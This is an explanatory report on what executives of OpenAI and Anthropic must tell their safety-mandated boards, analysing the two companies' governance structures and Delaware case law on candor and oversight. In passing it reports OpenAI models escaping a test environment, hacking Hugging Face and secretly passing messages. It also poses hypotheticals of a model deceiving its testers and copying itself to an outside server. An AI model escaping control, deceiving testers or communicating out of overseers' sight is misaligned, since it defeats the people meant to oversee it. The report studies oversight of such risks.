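# What executives of frontier AI companies must tell boards charged with safety

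## What is a safety-mandated board, and which AI companies have one?

A safety-mandated board is a board of directors, or a board committee, whose governing documents require it to put safety or a public mission above financial returns on at least some decisions. Two leading developers of frontier AI (today's most capable general-purpose models) have set up similar arrangements. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a committee of the foundation's board can stop a model's release. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors.

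Most members of these bodies have other jobs. They do not train the models, run the tests or read the incident logs, so they learn about dangerous capabilities and security failures largely from the company's executives. Executives have a legal obligation to keep their boards informed, but courts have defined it mainly in financial disputes over mergers, share sales and accounts. How it applies to a board charged with safety is much less settled.

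### Boards, officers and whom they serve

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, gives a board of directors the power to make decisions for a corporation. Directors decide by vote, and a single director can do little alone. The board appoints officers, led by a chief executive, to run the company from day to day, and it can dismiss them. An officer can also be a director. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on the board that supervises him. Boards often delegate part of their work, such as audit, pay or safety, to a committee of a few directors.

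Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, the duties of people who manage something on behalf of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and to make decisions with reasonable attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation's benefit rather than their own. The organisation's legal form determines what counts as its benefit.

Directors of an ordinary business corporation serve the company and its stockholders, and Delaware courts have generally taken this to mean pursuing the stockholders' financial return over time. The board may spend heavily on safety because accidents and lawsuits are expensive, but it has much less room to give up profit purely for the good of humanity.

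A nonprofit has no stockholders. It can earn money and own companies, but it cannot pay out profits to owners, and its directors serve the purpose written in its charter. The people this purpose is meant to help usually have no vote and often do not know they are beneficiaries, so the state's attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

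The public benefit corporation, or PBC, lies between the two. It has stockholders and can pay them dividends, but its directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter, quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

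The duty to weigh competing interests is loose. Under Delaware's statute, a director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A director who concludes that strong sales serve the mission better than a delayed launch would probably meet this standard. A director who hasn't been told the facts would have trouble doing even that, since the decision must be informed. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Both companies have therefore added other governance arrangements.

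### OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Its research needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Microsoft and other investors put in billions of dollars but had no vote in choosing the directors.

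By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner. When Toner joined, OpenAI (2021) introduced her as director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. The board's formal safety mandate was about as strong as a board can have, since the directors owed their duties to the mission and answered to no stockholders. That November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had lacked candor, and he returned within days.

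OpenAI's largely new board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024. When Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, joined that August, OpenAI listed Altman, its chief executive, among the committee's members, so he was helping to oversee his own safety decisions. In September, OpenAI reconstituted the committee without Altman and with Kolter as chair.

### The restructuring of 2025

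OpenAI then proposed to convert its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan. Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Jennings and Bonta let the transaction go ahead in October 2025 on conditions set out in two parallel documents, Delaware's statement of no objection and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). This report calls the two documents the restructuring agreements.

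The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. These shares let the Foundation alone appoint the PBC's directors, and they also let it remove them. The memorandum calls the power to appoint "sole" but doesn't use that word for the power to remove, which the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) had already described as non-exclusive in its November 2025 update. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself, or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, to create new shares that carry votes on directors. The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that would weaken those shares.

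The most unusual term is a rule in the PBC's charter. When directors decide what the California Attorney General's memorandum calls "safety and security issues", they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial returns. For example, a director voting on whether to release a model that is good at breaking into computers may not consider the revenue that a delay would cost. On other decisions, such as those about prices or data centres, directors weigh stockholders' interests along with other interests, as directors of a PBC ordinarily do.

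Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The California memorandum does not define the terms, and OpenAI has not published its own reading, as Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026. The rule clearly covers the release of a dangerous model. It is less clear whether it also covers decisions about how much computing power goes to safety research, or about whether engineers may use a new model internally before testing is finished. Both could be considered business decisions or safety decisions.

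The SSC is meant to apply the rule in practice. It remained a committee of the Foundation, so its members owe their duties in that role to the mission, not to stockholders. The committee oversees and reviews safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models across OpenAI. It can require the PBC to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, so outsiders have only summaries of its powers.

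There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the chair's own account, and it includes no dates or reasons. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects its overseers or that they ask for little. Still, two formal requests for delay suggest that the committee's power is more than nominal.

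### Two boards, mostly the same people

Under the agreements, the SSC's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. Kolter, the chair, may observe all meetings of that board and its committees, and has a right to the information its directors receive. When the restructuring closed, he was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026.

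The California memorandum gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have another director who served only on its board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Christiano also joined the SSC and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests frontier models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, apparently in that government post.

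The appointment came some weeks before the deadline. On a strict reading, it may not satisfy the memorandum, which calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, because Christiano was not yet a Foundation director in October 2025. Delaware's version only requires two Foundation directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page hostile to the company throughout, accepts that this condition is met, but it objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

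Overlap between the two boards has advantages. A Foundation director who also governs the PBC sees its plans at first hand, and on safety and security matters the mission-only rule applies in both seats, so the two roles don't legally conflict. The agreements also require directors with two seats to take annual training on their duties in each. But the Foundation's strongest power is to remove the PBC's directors, and most of the people who would vote on doing so are PBC directors themselves. It is also hard to approve a revenue plan on one board and then judge on the other, without considering the revenue, whether the models behind the plan are too dangerous.

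At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain read this as a sign that the Foundation's leaders do not see oversight as its job. One answer to a question about research staff may not support that conclusion, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body with the power to halt releases.

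### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), to which it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside the board who hold a special Class T stock. The stock pays nothing and mainly lets the trustees elect directors. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three with time and fundraising, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees also gained the right to be told in advance of certain major board actions.

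Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings for the sale describe the trust's current form. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are "financially disinterested" people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the final prospectus, that majority is four of the seven directors, with an extra approval requirement for one of the four. One of the five trustee seats was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors by majority vote. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, became a trustee in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

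Anthropic's seven co-founders in effect choose the other three directors. A company they own holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which is enough to fill those seats without other stockholders' support. Two of the co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, sit on the board, and Daniela Amodei chairs it.

The trust's majority on the board is only four to three, so a single vacancy can remove it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, described the position in early October, before the share sale. One of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. The trust therefore had no majority in practice while the seat stayed empty. The founders and employees acting together can also overrule the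 trust, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

Anthropic fits the definition of a safety-mandated board less well than OpenAI does. Its directors must balance the public benefit against stockholders' returns, and the filing's description of their duties includes nothing like OpenAI's mission-only rule. The trustees' main power is to replace directors, for example those who approved a reckless release, whereas OpenAI's SSC can stop the release itself. Anthropic fits better in one respect, because none of its trustees has a second seat on a board that must consider stockholders' interests, while nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors do.

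Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to ordinary corporations whose founders hold voting control through shares with extra votes. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024. None of the three is known to have a board or trust with a mandate to put safety ahead of returns.

### Part-time overseers

Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Vas Narasimhan, whom Anthropic's trustees put on its board, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Outside directors of large companies usually have careers of this kind, which helps make them independent, since someone who earns a living elsewhere can more easily risk annoying the chief executive. But because of their other jobs, they spend only a few days a year on the company and learn about it mostly from papers its officers have prepared.

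This is tolerable for a board that oversees finances, because outside auditors check the accounts against well-known rules. No outside check on safety at an AI company has comparable standing. When the SSC considers whether to hold back a model, the company's employees have run most of the tests, and its officers decide which results go into the summary. The committee can ask for more, and by Kolter's account it often does, but directors can only ask about things they have some idea of. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has its own staff for overseeing the PBC, though it may have some that OpenAI hasn't announced. The restructuring agreements oblige the PBC to lend the Foundation people and resources free of charge, but those people would be employees of the company under review.

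In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some employees had noticed models passing messages to each other as early as May but had not understood what it meant. In September, Not For Private Gain still could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures.

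## Where does an executive's duty to inform the board come from?

Delaware's corporation statute has no rule that officers must keep a board informed, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI's executives had to tell the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier failures. In *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*, the law professor O'Hare (2018) searched the statute and found only provisions that assume such reporting happens. Section 141(e), for example, protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. O'Hare disagreed with two experts on Delaware law who had inferred from this section that officers have a duty to report, because it also protects directors who rely on outside accountants and bankers, and it could hardly oblige those outsiders to keep the board informed.

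Judges have derived an executive's duty to inform the board from agency law, which governs anyone who acts on another's behalf, and fiduciary law, which supplies the duties of care and loyalty.

### Two duties called candor

Lawyers use "duty of candor" for two different obligations. H2O's *Duty of Candor* (2025), a note in an open-access casebook, covers both the duty of directors and officers to be candid with each other and their duty to be candid with stockholders. Faegre Drinker's *The Duty of Disclosure* (2026), a law firm's guide, uses the phrase as another name for the duty of disclosure that directors owe stockholders.

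*Malone v. Brincat* (1998) is a leading Delaware Supreme Court case on candor towards stockholders. Stockholders of Mercury Finance, a consumer lender, alleged that its directors had overstated its earnings for four years, reporting $120.7 million for 1996 when the true figure was $56.7 million. The court held that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information breach their duty even when they are not asking for a vote. When directors ask stockholders to act, for example by approving a merger, they must disclose everything material to that choice. At other times, Delaware's corporation statute does not require directors to tell stockholders anything about the company's finances or affairs, although federal securities law requires public companies to disclose a great deal.

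This arrangement suits stockholders, who make few decisions. But a board has to supervise the company all year, which it could not do if executives could keep quiet until they needed a vote. *Malone* is therefore a poor guide to what a chief executive owes the board, even though lawyers use the same name for both duties.

### The officer as agent

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. Corporate officers fit this description, since the board hires them, instructs them and can dismiss them. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out what agents must tell their principals. The *Restatement* summarises judge-made law and is published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts need not follow it but often do.

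Under section 8.11, which O'Hare quotes in full, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent "knows, has reason to know, or should know", if two conditions hold:

- The principal would want to be told, and the agent is aware of this or has grounds to be; or else the facts are material to the job the agent does for the principal. The principal can alter this condition by making its own wishes known.
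- The agent can pass the facts on without violating a superior duty to somebody else.

Suppose a board approves every release of a new AI model, and the company's head of research learns that the next model deceived its testers. The head of research has reason to know that the board would want this result, so the duty to inform applies even if no director has asked. The head of research could not avoid the duty by leaving the test report unread, because it also covers facts an agent should know. But officers only have to make a reasonable effort to inform the board, and a board that asks for two-page summaries has indicated that it does not want the raw logs.

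An officer can breach section 8.11 without being disloyal, so one who gained nothing by keeping quiet can still be in the wrong. California has a shorter rule of the same kind. Section 2020 of its Civil Code requires agents to use ordinary diligence to keep their principals informed of what they do in the course of the agency.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for corporate disputes, applied section 8.11 to a chief executive in *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016). The bank, a Yahoo stockholder, alleged that chief executive Marissa Mayer had asked a board committee to approve a large pay package for a job candidate while withholding the candidate's name, position and qualifications. The candidate, Henrique de Castro, became chief operating officer, lost the job fourteen months later and left with nearly $60 million. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster wrote that officers must give a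 board "the information that the directors need to perform their statutory and fiduciary roles". Because the bank was suing only to inspect company records, it needed only a credible suspicion of wrongdoing, and Laster did not have to decide whether Mayer had breached the duty.

### The officer as fiduciary

The fiduciary cases are older and carry more authority, because the state's highest court decided most of them. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP, an industrial firm, and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who were also Signal executives used UOP's own information to write a study for Signal that concluded any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. They did not show it to UOP's other directors, who approved a sale at $21. Paying $24 would have lowered Signal's expected return only from 15.7% to 15.5% and given UOP's other stockholders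 about $17 million more.

The Delaware Supreme Court held that Signal had not dealt fairly with UOP. It added that people who sit on the boards of two companies owe each one their full loyalty, even when the companies' interests conflict. That rule matters at OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors sit on two boards.

In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989), the executives deceived their board more actively. Macmillan, a large publisher, was for sale, and its chief executive, Edward Evans, secretly told the investment firm KKR what the rival bidder, Robert Maxwell, had offered. The directors didn't know about the tip when they gave KKR an option to buy part of the company, which cut the auction short. The court struck down the option.

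Two episodes earlier in the same takeover fight are closer to what could go wrong on a safety committee. When an investor called the Bass Group began buying shares, Macmillan's managers gave the board an alarming and false account of the group's past conduct, and the board relied on it completely. The trial judge found that, even if the managers believed the account, it "served more to propagandize the board than to enlighten it".

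Later, the board set up a committee of outside directors to assess management's plan to restructure the company, and the committee hired the investment bank Lazard to advise it. Nobody told the committee that Lazard had already spent more than 500 hours working on the plan with management. One outside director testified that knowing this would have given him "serious doubts" about the bank's independence. A safety committee could easily face the same problem with outside testers whom the company's executives had picked and worked with beforehand.

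The phrase lawyers quote most often on the subject also comes from *Macmillan*, where the court called candor an "unremitting obligation" and applied it to officers as well as directors. But Evans was both, so the case left some doubt about whether the obligation covers officers with no seat on the board.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) removed most of that doubt by holding explicitly that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. The board of First Niles, which owned a small Ohio bank, had decided to seek a buyer. According to the complaint, chief executive William Stephens and treasurer Lawrence Safarek never sent one bidder the documents it needed, and they told the board about the problem only after the bidder had withdrawn. Stephens stood to lose his job in a sale. The court assumed the facts in the complaint were true, as courts do at that stage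 of a case, and let the claims against both men proceed, even though Safarek was not a director.

### Reporting warning signs: the McDonald's ruling

Judges developed a duty of oversight for directors in a line of cases from *Caremark* (1996) through *Marchand* (2019) to *Boeing* (2021). Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery extended that duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). According to the complaint, David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, harassed employees himself, and his department ignored reports of sexual harassment. He also allegedly told the directors nothing about the problem, even though groups of workers had filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and walked out in thirty cities.

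The ruling requires officers to try in good faith to set up systems that bring them the information they and the board need. They must also look out for red flags, meaning signs of serious trouble, and either deal with them or report them upward. Red flags include information the board would wish to have, which is close to the language of section 8.11.

An officer's duty generally covers only their own area, so a finance chief need not monitor safety tests. *Important Ruling*, from the law firm Montgomery McCracken, explains that a chief executive's area is the whole company, and that a particularly egregious warning might oblige any officer to speak up. Liability is limited more strictly. To be liable, an officer must "consciously" fail to set up a reporting system or "consciously ignore" red flags, in the words quoted by another law firm, Morris James, so even gross carelessness is not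 enough.

That would matter in a case like the Hugging Face incident. An officer who saw the models' messages in May 2026 but honestly failed to understand them, as did the employees who noticed them, would not have consciously ignored a warning. An officer who understood them and decided the board didn't need to know would be at much greater legal risk.

In its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against Fairhurst before trial on a procedural ground, because the stockholders had sued without first demanding that the board do so. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court had also dismissed the claims against the directors. The January ruling remains a statement of what officers owe, but no court decided whether Fairhurst had breached those duties.

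### What the cases settle

An executive may not mislead the board, and no one in this debate disputes that. The ban goes well beyond outright lies. Evans breached his duty partly by keeping quiet about a fact that made the auction look fairer than it was. The Court of Chancery calls this conduct "fraud on the board". In a 2009 case against Maurice Greenberg, the former head of the insurer AIG, it said that such fraud typically involves insiders who conceal their own or each other's wrongdoing, or "information that the insiders fear will be used by the independent directors" to act against the insiders' wishes.

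That last category does not depend on money. It seems to fit an executive who holds back a bad test result for fear that the directors will delay a launch.

The cases also strongly support a duty to disclose facts that bear on a decision the board is about to make. The hidden study in *Weinberger* bore on the sale price, the tip in *Macmillan* on the choice of bidder, and the ignored request in *Gantler* on whether the sale would go ahead at all. In all three, though, the insiders had divided loyalties or something personal to lose. The same is true of *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the source of the current test for what is material to directors.

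O'Hare argues from this pattern that the courts asked whether insiders had been candid in order to judge whether a self-interested deal was fair, and did not create a free-standing duty to disclose. She quotes *Big Lots Stores v. Bain Capital*, in which a Court of Chancery judge said that a director has "not a general duty to disclose everything the director knows" about the company's transactions.

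The Disney litigation suggests that she has a point. Michael Eisner, Disney's chief executive, hired his friend Michael Ovitz as president and later dismissed him at great expense. In 2005 the Court of Chancery found that Eisner had failed to keep the board informed and had pressed it to approve his decisions, but held that he had breached no duty. Both sides had treated officers and directors as owing the same duties, so the court did not consider whether Eisner owed the board more as chief executive than as a director.

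An executive with no personal stake who leaves a test result out of the papers for a release decision has probably breached the agency rule. Whether that executive has also breached a fiduciary duty depends on the reason for the omission. Hiding the result to get the release approved looks like fraud on the board. Leaving it out by mistake is at most a failure of care, which is much harder to prove in Delaware because courts there require something close to recklessness.

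### Must officers volunteer what nobody has asked for?

Much of what a safety committee needs to know is unrelated to any pending decision. For example, a model may show a new ability months before anyone proposes to release it, or a security team may notice several near misses.

In *Senior Corporate Officers and the Duty of Candor*, Barclift (2006) argued that chief executives and chief financial officers have a separate, affirmative duty to tell the board about such matters. Barclift, a law professor who had been a company's general counsel, wrote after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. WorldCom's investigators had found nothing in the board's papers that should have alerted its directors to the accounting fraud, because the executives running the fraud controlled those papers. Barclift thought executives would give the board only the minimum if they had no duty to volunteer information.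 She also argued that this duty is continuous, because the board needs the information for its own duty of oversight, which never lapses.

She also objected to how the courts had assigned blame. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved its sale after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, who did not explain how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held the directors liable for failing to inform themselves. It did not separately examine what the chief executive, as their agent, should have told them.

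Barclift's proposed duty would require officers to brief the board only on matters that need stockholders' approval and on those that directly affect the directors' ability to oversee significant business. A board could say in bylaws or employment contracts how much it wanted to hear, and courts would use those documents to judge what was material. Courts would also show less than their usual deference to business decisions, on the view that withholding information from the board is not a business decision. Barclift conceded that Delaware's courts had not yet defined such a duty, and she relied heavily on the words "unremitting obligation" in *Macmillan*, a case about a corrupted auction.

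O'Hare reviewed the cases twelve years later and was not convinced that the duty existed. She found that the decisions lawyers cite for it involve insiders who dealt with the company for their own benefit, took an opportunity that belonged to it, or took part in fraud or covered it up. She thought *Gantler* further weakened Barclift's position, because if officers' duties are identical to directors' duties, and directors have no general duty to volunteer information, then officers have none either.

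*Yahoo* was the obvious counterexample, but O'Hare gave several reasons to discount it. Laster decided the agency point even though neither party had argued it. Mayer was also a director and arguably owed the committee the information in that role, so the agency discussion was unnecessary to the result. O'Hare also found that none of the earlier cases Laster cited established a duty to inform under agency law alone.

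Her argument from *Gantler* is the least persuasive of these. The Supreme Court was deciding whether officers are fiduciaries at all, and it did not mention agency law. Even if officers and directors share the duties of care and loyalty, officers, who work full-time under the board's instructions, could owe a further duty. A director who attends a few meetings a year and a chief executive who runs the company could owe the same duty of loyalty and still have very different things to report.

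The *McDonald's* ruling, which came after O'Hare's article, also weakens her conclusion. An officer who must report red flags upward has to volunteer at least some information, whether or not the board is about to vote. But this duty is narrower than the one Barclift wanted. It covers signs of serious trouble, and a surprising jump in a model's abilities may not look like trouble to the people who worked to achieve it. The same trial judge also decided both *Yahoo* and *McDonald's*, and the Delaware Supreme Court could take a different view.

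Officers below the chief executive may not have to tell the board directly. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many states but not Delaware have used as a template for their own statutes, requires an officer to pass material information to whomever the officer reports to, through the regular channels. Under that rule, a head of safety who reports to the chief executive has done enough by telling the chief executive, who must then tell the board. The McDonald's ruling also refers to reporting upward, which for most officers means to a boss. If the chief executive withholds the information, the board may never learn of it, even though everyone below the chief executive has complied.

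Many executives may not know about this duty. O'Hare cites a 2009 survey in which more than 42% of responding public companies said their lawyers had not advised senior officers about their fiduciary duties. She proposed writing a duty to inform into each company's bylaws rather than waiting for the courts.

### Officers of a charity

All the companies in these cases had stockholders, but the OpenAI Foundation has none, and the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 was the board of a charity. The main case linking companies with stockholders to charities is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's attorney general challenged a deal involving the F.M. Kirby Foundation's stock in Alleghany, a company in which the Kirby family had a large stake. Family members also ran the foundation, a charity, so they had interests on both sides of the deal.

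The Delaware Supreme Court held that a charity organised as a corporation comes under corporate law rather than the stricter law of trusts. A trustee generally may not deal with the trust for personal benefit, even on fair terms, while corporate law allows such a deal if it is fair or if independent and fully informed directors approve it. But the court added that such a charity exists for a limited purpose, so the people who control it have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets.

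If corporate law governs a charity's directors, *Gantler* probably applies to its officers too. Agency law supports the same conclusion, since section 8.11 requires only a principal and an agent, and a charity can be a principal. This is inference, however. *Oberly* was about self-dealing by the people in control, not what officers must report, and Delaware's courts do not appear to have ruled on a charity's chief executive who kept safety information from the board.

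The special duty could matter to the dispute between Barclift and O'Hare. O'Hare accepts that insiders must speak up when silence would be disloyal. In an ordinary company, an executive who withheld a worrying test result to protect a profitable launch might claim to have been serving the stockholders. An executive of a charity whose purpose is safe AI could not claim that, because the charity does not exist to make the launch profitable, so the silence would look disloyal even if the executive gained nothing personally. Even on O'Hare's narrow reading, then, officers of a safety charity may have more to disclose than officers of a business.

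In 2023 this reasoning would have applied fairly directly to Altman, because he sat on the nonprofit's board. It has applied less directly since the restructuring, because the SSC belongs to the Foundation while the people who train and test the models work for OpenAI Group.

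## Which body is owed the information, and what may be held back?

An officer owes information to the organisation they serve. Most companies have one board, so it is clear whom the officer must tell, but OpenAI has two. OpenAI Group PBC employs the executives who run research and testing, while the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a separate legal entity. An executive who reported a dangerous test result to the PBC's directors but not to the SSC could have met every fiduciary duty that Delaware's courts have recognised so far.

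### Why ownership matters

When a parent company owns all of a subsidiary, the law largely treats their interests as one. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), Panhandle owned all of Anadarko and was about to distribute Anadarko's shares to its own stockholders. Before doing so, Panhandle had Anadarko accept contract terms that favoured Panhandle. Once independent, Anadarko sued, arguing that its former directors should have protected the people who were about to become its owners. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and its stockholders.

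Although *Anadarko* was about contracts rather than information, it suggests that an executive of a wholly owned subsidiary rarely has a good reason to keep secrets from the parent. If the Foundation owned all of OpenAI Group, it could ask for any test log on the SSC's behalf, and an executive who refused would be defying the company's only owner.

The Foundation owns much less than that. It received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

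Officers of a partly owned company must consider its other stockholders, so they cannot treat the parent's wishes as the company's interests. Giving the parent confidential information can breach their duty. An OpenAI executive reluctant to send the PBC's files to the Foundation could cite *Weinberger*, where two directors used UOP's information to benefit its majority owner.

The restructuring agreements weaken this argument on safety issues. The usual reason for withholding a partly owned company's information from its parent is that outside stockholders might lose money if the parent had it. Under the mission-only rule, the PBC's directors must not give that risk any weight on safety issues.

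The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the PBC the same mission as the Foundation and extends the rule to "all actions and decisions" that SSC members take in that role. Not For Private Gain interprets this as part of the definition of a safety and security issue. If that reading is correct, an SSC request for test results is a safety and security issue, and the PBC's directors could not refuse it on the ground that the answer might delay a profitable launch.

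But the rule governs how directors decide and does not make the PBC's officers agents of the Foundation. Delaware courts do not appear to have considered whether two companies with the same mission should be treated as one.

### What OpenAI's executives owe the SSC

Fiduciary law alone gives the SSC little right to information from the PBC's executives. Most of them hold no position at the Foundation, so they owe its committee roughly the same duty they owe anyone they deal with, not to defraud it. Sam Altman is an exception, because he is both a director of the Foundation and the PBC's chief executive. Under *Weinberger*, someone who serves two companies must be fully loyal to each. Hiding a bad test result from the Foundation's safety committee would be very hard to reconcile with that duty, even if directors have no general duty to volunteer everything they know.

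Other employees can take on a duty to the Foundation by doing its work. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the Foundation's behalf and was the Foundation's agent for that task, regardless of who paid the lawyer's salary. A test engineer whom the PBC lent to the SSC would also be the Foundation's agent for that work. Under section 8.11 of the *Restatement*, the engineer would have to tell the committee about facts material to the work, unless doing so would violate a superior duty to the PBC.

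The SSC can seek such help through the contract under which the PBC lends the Foundation staff and resources. The terms are strong. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the PBC cannot end the contract without the Foundation's written consent. But the decision is made by the Foundation's whole board, which overlaps heavily with the PBC's, rather than by the SSC. The published terms also don't oblige anyone to volunteer information, so the SSC has to know what to ask for.

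The SSC's approval right, which comes from a separate contract, should give it a stronger claim to information. An approval means little if the people asking for it can hide the facts, and Delaware courts sometimes read a promise of honesty into a contract for that reason. In *Dieckman v. Regency* (2017), the managers of a partnership had a conflict of interest in a merger, and the partnership's contract protected the deal from challenge if outside investors approved it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the contract implied a promise not to mislead the investors to get their approval. If the SSC cleared a model based on a doctored summary, it could make a similar argument.

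That promise would bind the PBC, as the party to the contract, not the executive who wrote the summary. It would also help only when there was something to approve. According to the memorandum, the approval right is to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Testimony from Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, suggests this practice includes some kind of briefing before a release. Nothing public shows that it includes reports of a near miss in a training run, or of a new ability in a model that nobody yet plans to release.

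Kolter also has his own right to information, but only to what the PBC's directors receive. The California memorandum entitles him to everything "regularly shared with the PBC Board", and to anything else on safety and security that the board receives. By contrast, the Delaware Department of Justice's summary says the right covers information shared with "PBC directors", which could include a phone call from Altman to two of them. A lawyer could argue that such a call falls outside California's wording, because the board as a body received nothing. Neither version sets a deadline for giving Kolter the information.

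The remaining way for information to reach the SSC is through directors who sit on both boards. Suppose one of them learns at a PBC meeting that a model has copied itself to an outside server. As a PBC director, she must keep the company's secrets, but as a Foundation director, she owes the Foundation her full loyalty. On a safety matter, both roles require her to serve the same mission, so it is hard to see what PBC interest she would protect by not telling the SSC. The annual training for directors in her position is meant to make this clear, though the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

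If the SSC relies on Kolter's right and the overlap between the boards, it can learn only what executives have told the PBC's directors. The PBC's board could largely solve this by instructing its officers to report safety matters directly to the SSC. Under section 8.11, the board's known wishes help determine what its agents must report, and the board should be able to specify the recipient just as easily.

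### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic has only one board, which has its own safety and risk committee. The committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anthropic's executives owe this committee candor directly because it belongs to the board they serve. The executives of OpenAI's public benefit corporation do not owe OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee candor in the same direct way.

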